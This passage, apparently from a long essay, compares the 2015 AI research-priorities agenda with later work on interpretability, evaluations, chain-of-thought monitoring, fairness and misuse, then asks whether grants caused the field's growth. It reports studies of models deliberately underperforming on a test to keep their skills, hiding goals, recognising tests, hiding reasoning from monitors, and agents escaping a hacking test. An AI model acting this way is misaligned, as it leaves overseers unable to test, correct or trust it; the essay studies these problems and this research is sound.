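|---|---|
| Which utility function should designers write? | Which goals, if any, has training produced? |
| Do guarantees about the modules add up to a guarantee about the agent? | Which parts of the network do what? |
| Can designers make an agent indifferent to shutdown? | Does the model accept shutdown in tests, and would it do so elsewhere? |
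| Can an agent prove that its successor is safe? | Which habits pass to a successor that learns from the model's output? |

An experiment from July 2025 illustrates the last row. Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the numbers contained no mention of owls. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. A theory of self-trust based on proofs would not have led anyone to look for this effect.

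The list did leave room for other designs by calling for a theory that could cover systems outside the standard agent framework. Its first example of such systems is "powerful prediction systems". Language models fit that description, but the list asks nothing further about them. The survey goes further and discusses an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, warning that it might shape its answers to get its user to run experiments for it.

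People closer to deep learning did no better at first. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems which only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". Taylor and colleagues came closest to anticipating chatbots. They imagined a system that learns from one person's answers to past questions how that person would answer new ones. They suggested training it to produce answers that a second network couldn't tell from human ones, but noted that if the second network could judge only grammar, the first would learn to write grammatical nonsense. They also wondered whether imitating an expert might require a detailed model of the expert's psychology. Developers eventually built successful chatbots by training models to predict text by millions of people, then training them on examples of good answers.

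Another question in the survey was whether tools and oracles would remain tools and oracles if they could modify themselves. In practice, developers used ordinary software to turn the oracles into agents. A model writes a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Customers wanted agents because an assistant that repairs code is worth more than one that describes the repair.

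### Looking inside a network

The survey explained why people would need to inspect an AI system. A capable AI with harmful goals could behave well in containment in order to get out, so good behaviour there would prove little. The survey concluded that transparency might be even more important than containment, and asked which designs would let people read a system's beliefs and goals from outside. It did not say how to do this with a neural network.

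An obvious approach is to look at one unit at a time and see what makes it respond. Researchers were already making such pictures for vision networks in 2013, but most units turn out to respond to several unrelated things. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022, with very small networks, why this happens. Suppose a layer has two units but needs to represent three concepts. The network can give each concept a direction, 120 degrees apart:

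a = (1, 0), b = (−½, √3/2), c = (−½, −√3/2).

We can read how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each unit's activity by the matching number in the concept's direction, adding the products and counting a negative result as 0. If only a is present, the activity is (1, 0) and the readings for a, b and c are 1, 0 and 0. If a and b are both present, the activity is (½, √3/2) and the readings are ½, ½ and 0, which is less accurate. The scheme works well as long as few concepts occur together. Each unit takes part in several concepts, so the concepts are visible only as directions.

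A *sparse autoencoder* searches for these directions. It is a second, simpler network that turns a layer's activity x into a long list of non-negative numbers f, called features, and then tries to rebuild x from them. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ,

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second pushes most features to zero, so that each input activates only a few. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents. To check a guess, they change the feature and see what the model does.

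In May 2024 Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held that feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how features affect one another. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active, followed by features for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

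Tegmark has worked in this field himself. In 2023 he and Wes Gurnee fed place names to Llama 2 models and found that a linear formula could recover a place's latitude and longitude from a model's internal activity. Such a formula, called a probe, shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

The most relevant test of the survey's question came in March 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting known errors in reward models, then asked four teams to find that goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The result is encouraging, but the successful teams also searched the training data, and the researchers knew there was a goal to find because they had planted it.

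These methods have serious limits. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries accounted for only about 65% of the variation in the layer they described, and the tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that autoencoder features detected harmful requests less reliably than ordinary probes, and gave the method lower priority. Some information also doesn't fit a list of separate features. Later that year, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text as a position along a curve, which a feature dictionary splits into overlapping pieces. Because of these limits, a person who finds no sign of a bad goal in a model can't yet conclude that it has none.

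### Testing and predicting abilities

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" deserves some credit on testing. A single clause in its section on long-term control called for "reliable and secure test-beds for AI systems at a variety of capability levels". Governments and companies have since built large teams to test AI systems. The word "secure" also looks well chosen after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability in July 2026. But the clause doesn't mention the main reason for today's tests, which is that nobody knows what a new model can do until they try it.

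Developers can predict one thing quite well. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for a language model's average prediction error:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of words or word fragments in the training text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and 300 billion fragments, which gives about 1.99. Chinchilla had only 70 billion weights but 1.4 trillion fragments, which gives about 1.94 for a similar amount of computation. Chinchilla did better on most tests, as the formula suggests. Later researchers found errors in the published constants, so these figures are approximate.

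Such *scaling laws* gave companies a reason to spend far more on training, because they could estimate the improvement in advance. The survey had at least raised the question of how quickly hardware would improve, and it cited evidence that better algorithms mattered nearly as much. But the laws predict average error over all text, and a small fall in that average may or may not mean that a model has learned to exploit software flaws, so someone has to test for that separately.

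Testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can rule it out. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, testers who try 100 times have a 37% chance of seeing no success. A million users will make many more attempts, and some will find better instructions than the testers did.

Models can also do badly on tests on purpose. In December 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test. In runs where the model came across a document saying that a high score would lead developers to remove its arithmetic skills, its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%.

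To behave differently in an evaluation, a model must recognise that it is in one. Joe Needham and colleagues tested this ability in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations related to being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good results had partly depended on recognising the tests. The survey had asked, as a question about containment, whether a general AI could live in a virtual environment "that doesn't reveal that it's a virtual environment". The same problem now affects almost every safety test.

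### Reading a model's written reasoning

Since 2022 researchers have found that language models solve hard problems better if they first write out intermediate steps, and developers now train them to do so at length. This gives people a useful record to monitor, which the drafters had no reason to expect. In a 2025 study at OpenAI, a second model that read the reasoning as well as the actions caught 95% of systematic cheating on programming tasks, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions.

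The nearest idea in the early agendas is Paul Christiano's suggestion, which Taylor and colleagues discussed, that a system should produce a report along with each action. A program that writes novels, for example, might list the books it had copied from. Copying is easier than detecting copying, so even a supervisor more intelligent than the program may need this help. But Taylor and colleagues saw no general way to decide what a report should contain, since a system might misbehave in a way that nobody had anticipated. Free-form reasoning partly solves this, because a model may write down a plan to cheat without being asked about it.

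The remaining problem is whether a model's written reasoning accurately shows how it reached its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with a hint to the answer, such as a line in a file's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Scott Emmons and colleagues at DeepMind replied that this matters less for complicated plans. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but if it has to write out the steps to work out a plan, a monitor has a good chance of seeing them.

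Monitoring a model's reasoning works as a defence only while the model needs to write that reasoning in ordinary language. A developer could train a model to reason in its internal activity instead, or penalize suspicious reasoning and so teach the model to hide it. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several competing companies called monitoring a "fragile" opportunity and asked developers to consider how changes to the way models reason would affect it before making them.

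### Harm to people and harm through people

The 2015 priorities mention race and gender only in the economics part, in a remark that automation might increase inequality between groups. The document does not discuss whether an AI system might treat individuals unfairly when it scores loan applicants or defendants.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program used in American courts, had rated 45% of Black defendants who didn't reoffend as likely to reoffend, compared with 23% of white defendants who didn't. The program's maker answered that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that both claims can be true.

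| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 25 |
| People rated high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Of these, people who will reoffend | 30 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Others rated high risk by mistake | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 75 (13%) |

The program's high ratings are equally reliable in both groups, and it finds 60% of future offenders in each. Yet a person who won't reoffend is three times as likely to get a high rating in group A as in group B. If the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can make all three figures equal. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most, even with more accurate statistics. This disputed requirement would have been a clear example for the 2015 document's section on validity.

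False statements by language models are a different kind of harm. Hendrycks and colleagues described fluent explanations that models had made up, and noted that larger models repeated common misconceptions more often. Part of the cause is how people score models. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing earns 0.3 points on average. If the test also takes away a point for each error, guessing averages −0.4, and "I don't know" becomes the better choice. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that most tests still reward guessing.

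The survey listed persuasive ability among the skills that could make an AI dangerous, but the research it proposed on persuasion mostly concerned a contained AI convincing people to release it. It suggested experiments in which a person plays the AI and tries to talk a guard into letting it out, and studies of how the guards of nuclear weapons prevent unauthorised use. It did not propose studying how AI might persuade the public. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2025 by having almost 77,000 British participants talk with language models about political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, a larger gain than personalising the arguments produced. The most persuasive versions also tended to make more false claims.

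The 2015 definition of security was about manipulation by "unauthorised parties", so it left out misuse by authorised users. A customer who asks a working chatbot how to grow a virus, for example, is an authorised party using the product as designed. The drafters worried about cyberattacks and terrorists with autonomous weapons, but not about AI that teaches people dangerous skills. The survey mentioned engineered pandemics only as an example of a danger that good policy had helped avoid. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute wrote a short paragraph on misuse by operators, suggested requiring the agreement of many operators, and called the subject "very underexplored".

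In April 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published a test on practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. Growing a virus also takes materials and practical skill, so the test can't show how much a novice would gain. But the next month Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make biological weapons.

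### What people knew in 2015

The drafters' best defence is that they never claimed to cover everything, and the survey's compilers expected that important questions were missing. The network design behind today's language models dates from 2017, two years after the conference, so nobody in 2015 can reasonably be blamed for omitting scaling laws for language models, the monitoring of written reasoning, or chatbots that answer questions about viruses. Amodei and colleagues, who included researchers from Google Brain and OpenAI, wrote a year and a half later and also built their examples around a robot.

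The defence is much weaker for fairness. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney showed that Google searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Researchers held a workshop on fairness in machine learning at a leading conference in December 2014, a month before the meeting in Puerto Rico. Yet the list left out unfair decisions that existing systems were already making, while including self-modifying agents, which nobody had built. It also included privacy, which already had a literature, so the existence of a fairness literature is a weak reason for leaving fairness out.

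Interpretability falls somewhere in between. Pictures of what vision networks detect had existed for over a year, and so had the paper on adversarial examples, "Intriguing properties of neural networks." "Intriguing properties" also questioned whether single units carry the meaning. The survey shows that people at the Future of Life Institute understood why inspection mattered before anybody had a method that worked on large networks, but the argument wasn't included in the shorter text that thousands of people endorsed.

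## Grants, paper counts and surveys: did the list cause the growth?

Research on many of the 2015 topics grew after January 2015, but so did research on almost everything connected with deep learning, so growth alone is weak evidence that the list caused it. Grants are the easiest influence to trace because they leave a record of who received money and what those people did next.

### The 2015 grants

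In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Elon Musk provided up to $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, added $1,186,000, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). The institute's archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, now lists a total of $6.5 million.

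| Kind of grant | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | About $5 million |
| A centre for AI strategy, led from Oxford by Nick Bostrom | 1 | $1.5 million |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 |

About ten of the research projects dealt with reliability, verification or explanation, and about as many with values, preferences or ethics. Six dealt with law, jobs, weapons or strategy, and three with agents that modify or reason about themselves.

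The grants were small. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. But the field was small too. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Spread over three years, $7 million is about $2.3 million a year, more than the two budgets combined.

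The programme funded relatively little deep learning research. Open Philanthropy suspected that one reason was that the institute had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew.

### What became of six grants

Russell's project on value learning at Berkeley has the clearest legacy. His group published "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" in 2016 and thanked the Future of Life Institute alongside several other funders. That year Open Philanthropy helped Russell set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which still exists. The grant was about $5.6 million, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history based on 323 dated events. Russell had worked on inverse reinforcement learning since 2000, so the 2015 money didn't start his research, but it may have helped him establish the center.

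At Oxford, Owain Evans studied how to infer preferences from people who procrastinate or plan badly. He and two colleagues had a paper on this by the end of 2015, only months after the grants began, so they had probably started the work before the grants. The topic remained a small research area. Evans later moved to language models and was a senior author on the 2025 experiments on emergent misalignment and on the model that passed on its preference for owls to another model.

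The grants for reliable machine learning did more to connect researchers than to build institutions. One went to Tom Dietterich at Oregon State University, who studied how a system can detect unfamiliar inputs. In 2019 he and Dan Hendrycks published a widely used test of how well vision networks cope with blur, noise and bad weather, though the grant was at most one of several causes. The programme also supported a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student, ran at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that year. Steinhardt and Christiano had received grants, and Amodei had sat on the panel that reviewed the proposals.

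AI Impacts, a project to forecast AI progress, received one of the smallest grants. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported that $49,310 would pay for a part-time researcher for a year. Katja Grace and her colleagues, including Evans, later ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers. Bostrom and Müller had already used this method. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reproduces the letter they sent to the 100 most cited people in AI for a survey that Bostrom wanted to use in his 2014 book.

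Heather Roff's project on autonomous weapons examined what "meaningful human control" requires. She co-wrote a briefing for diplomats in 2016 and catalogued weapons that already had autonomous functions. Her work contributed to a debate that had begun before the grant but did not produce a lasting research group.

MIRI proposed to study corrigible agents, agents embedded in their environments, cooperation between agents, and ontology identification, so it was working directly on some of the most neglected long-term questions from 2015. Research on corrigibility grew later, mainly through tests of language models that draw little on MIRI's mathematics. Embedded agency and ontology identification are still small fields, and MIRI has moved on to policy and communication.

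Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) tried to estimate what would have happened without the programme. It identified four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others as promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These recipients would probably have done similar work anyway. By the time of the update, grantees had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or attended 87 workshops.

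Those judgements are useful but not independent. Daniel Dewey, who made the judgement about the best projects, had helped draft the list and run the grant competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. He had low confidence in that judgement because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned that researchers would label work they were going to do anyway as safety research.

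### Counting papers

The number of AI safety papers depends heavily on how safety is defined. One of the broadest counts comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 English-language articles published between 2018 and 2023. The number per year grew by 312%, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research.

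Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, using a written definition. They then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to label a much larger set, and trained a classifier on the result. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools*, the definition covers robustness, explanation, bias and verification. It leaves out most privacy research, surveys of researchers and research agendas, so the 2015 list itself would not count. Articles on public policy are also less likely to qualify. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the total about the list's economic and legal items.

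A newer page, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, gives 11,829 articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) is the best source on growth by topic before ChatGPT. Toner and Acharya started from groups of papers that cite one another and kept eight in which most papers seemed relevant.

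- Robustness had 6,154 papers. There were almost none before 2014, and growth became rapid around 2017. The group on testing and verifying learned systems was the smallest of its three, with 781.
- Interpretability had 5,004 papers and also grew rapidly in the late 2010s.
- Reward learning, which includes inverse reinforcement learning, had 4,039. It already had a steady output in the early 2010s and grew less dramatically afterwards.

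Together these papers made up less than 1% of AI research. Much of the work on reward learning was meant to make robots respond better to their users, so not all of it was an answer to the drafters' concerns.

The newest count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, excluding the last of the 2026 conferences. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026.

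| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Place in the 2015 priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Absent; in the companion survey |
| Alignment training | 457 | Present, as learning values |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Covered only by the broad definition of security |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) | 286 | Covered only by the same definition |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Absent |
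| Agent foundations | 27 | Present, at length |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Present |
| Control of possibly untrustworthy systems | 9 | Present, mainly as containment |

Agent foundations ranks low, although the drafters described it in detail. Interpretability, which was not on their list, ranks first. The low figure for policy means little, because few policy researchers submit their work to machine learning conferences.

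The classifier found only nine safety papers in 2019, although these conferences accepted many more than that on adversarial examples that year. It must have put most of those in a separate category for reliability. The growth rate therefore covers work on advanced AI and misalignment, but not all the fields on the 2015 list.

All these counts miss research that companies don't publish. Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI from five large companies and several leading American universities. They warn that companies increasingly keep their findings internal.

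### What AI researchers say about safety

AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences whether society should prioritize research on reducing the risks of AI more than it does now.

| Year | Respondents | Response rate | Wanted more or much more priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Just under half |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

The low response rates leave a lot of room for error. If 70% of the 15% who answered in 2023 wanted more priority, that is only about 10% of everyone AI Impacts invited. The true share could be anywhere from 10% to 95%, depending on what the others think. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in such a survey, though AI Impacts tried to limit this by not mentioning risk in its invitations. The 2023 survey also drew on six conferences and journals, while the earlier two drew on the same two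 conferences.

Some social scientists have criticised the 2023 survey for treating AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. This objection is stronger against the survey's forecasts than against its question about priorities, which asked researchers for their opinion.

Nearly all the change came between 2016 and 2022, and the 2022 survey closed months before ChatGPT's release. Opinion therefore seems to have shifted before the large increase in conference papers. But there is no comparable survey from before the open letter, so the results can't show whether the letter changed anyone's mind.

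### Money, respectability or commerce

The list may have caused growth by bringing in money and people. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Musk as saying that he was giving $10 million because leading researchers had called AI safety important. This is direct evidence about his reasons, but the quotation comes from the organisation that received his money, and he had already warned publicly about AI in 2014. Open Philanthropy also reports that an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and that Russell then argued for including similar topics in one of the agency's calls for proposals.

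Open Philanthropy's own spending soon exceeded these sums. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts its funding for technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015 and $43.2 million in 2017, including a single $30 million grant to OpenAI. The list can't account for all of this growth, because GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew, had begun looking into AI risk before it heard of the Puerto Rico conference.

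The money explains much less of the recent growth. By 2026, only 150 of the 954 conference safety papers whose full text was available had a link to any of the safety organisations or funders on a list compiled for *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. Across all years, 120 papers credited Open Philanthropy and eight credited the Future of Life Institute. The count starts in 2019, after most of the 2015 grants had ended, so it understates the institute's early influence. But most of the growth took place outside the groups that funders supported, so funders can hardly have caused it.

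Another possibility is that the letter made existing research respectable. Many of the fields already existed. The adversarial-example papers that Toner and Acharya found to be the most cited in robustness predate the conference. The most cited interpretability paper is from 2014, and the three most cited works on reward learning are from 2000, 2004 and 2009. Frey and Osborne circulated their job forecast in 2013, and DARPA's programme on verified vehicle software began in 2012.

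The letter might still have changed who was willing to work on these subjects. GiveWell observed that mainstream computer scientists had paid limited attention to the risks of advanced AI before the letter. A doctoral student who wanted to study misaligned AI could afterwards cite the signatures of Hinton, LeCun and Bengio. This effect seems plausible and would explain how a short letter could matter more than small grants, but nobody has good data on it. Researchers rarely record that they chose a subject because it had become respectable, and some applicants may only have changed how they described their work.

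The third explanation is that commercial deep learning would have produced these fields without the 2015 list, because companies need chatbots that follow instructions and resist abuse. The timing supports this for language models. Safety's share of conference papers almost tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT's release. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers mentioning RLHF or similar terms in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. It also finds that interpretability attracted a great deal of research with only about $1 million in recorded grants.

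Other areas of AI also grew quickly without an open letter of this kind. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that the number of articles on medical AI grew by 213% between 2019 and 2024, and the number on language models by 886%. Safety research also grew faster in China and India than in the United States, although the grants had gone mostly to American and British teams. Over the same years, safety articles with American authors increased by 66%, those with Chinese authors by 365% and those with Indian authors by 1,481%. Part of this difference is due to low starting points in China and India.

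Commercial demand doesn't explain all of the growth, because some of the methods came before the products. Christiano and his colleagues published their work on human preferences in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and several of them were motivated by long-term safety. Without them, companies would probably still have found some way to make language models follow instructions. It is much less clear whether they would have found it as soon, or used a method with as much safety research behind it. Toner and Acharya suggest that European data protection law also helped interpretability grow in Europe, because it may include a right to an explanation.

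### Comparisons that could separate them

A useful test would compare topics on the list with similar topics that the drafters left out. Suppose the number of papers on listed topics grew eightfold after 2015, and the number on similar unlisted topics grew sixfold. Being on the list could then account for an extra factor of about 1.3, and general causes for the rest. Researchers would have to match the topics by their size and growth rate before 2015, because the drafters may have picked topics that were already popular, or neglected ones that needed help.

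Existing figures allow a rough version of this test, and the result counts against the idea that the list caused the growth. Reward learning, which was on the list, grew less dramatically in the late 2010s than two topics the list did not name, interpretability and robustness to adversarial examples. Three topics are too few to settle the question, and the comparison would miss any effect the letter had on AI safety as a whole.

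The effect of the money would be easier to measure. About eight of the 37 funded projects were below the cut-off until Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Someone could compare the later careers of those applicants with those of applicants who narrowly missed funding, since the two groups should have been similar at the start. The rejected proposals are confidential, so the Future of Life Institute would have to make the comparison itself or give others access. With only about eight projects in one group, the comparison would detect only a large effect.

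Citation counts can't replace such comparisons. The average safety article in the Emerging Technology Observatory's data had 28 citations, against 16 for AI articles in general, which shows that other researchers noticed the work but not why anyone began it. A researcher may cite the 2015 priorities to justify a project that was already finished, and someone who chose a career after the Puerto Rico conference may never cite them.

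The evidence suggests that the list and the grants played a modest role in the early years. They helped a few people, especially at Berkeley and AI Impacts, and probably made it easier for others to take the subject seriously. Commercial deep learning more likely caused most of the later growth in papers, including those on topics the drafters never mentioned.
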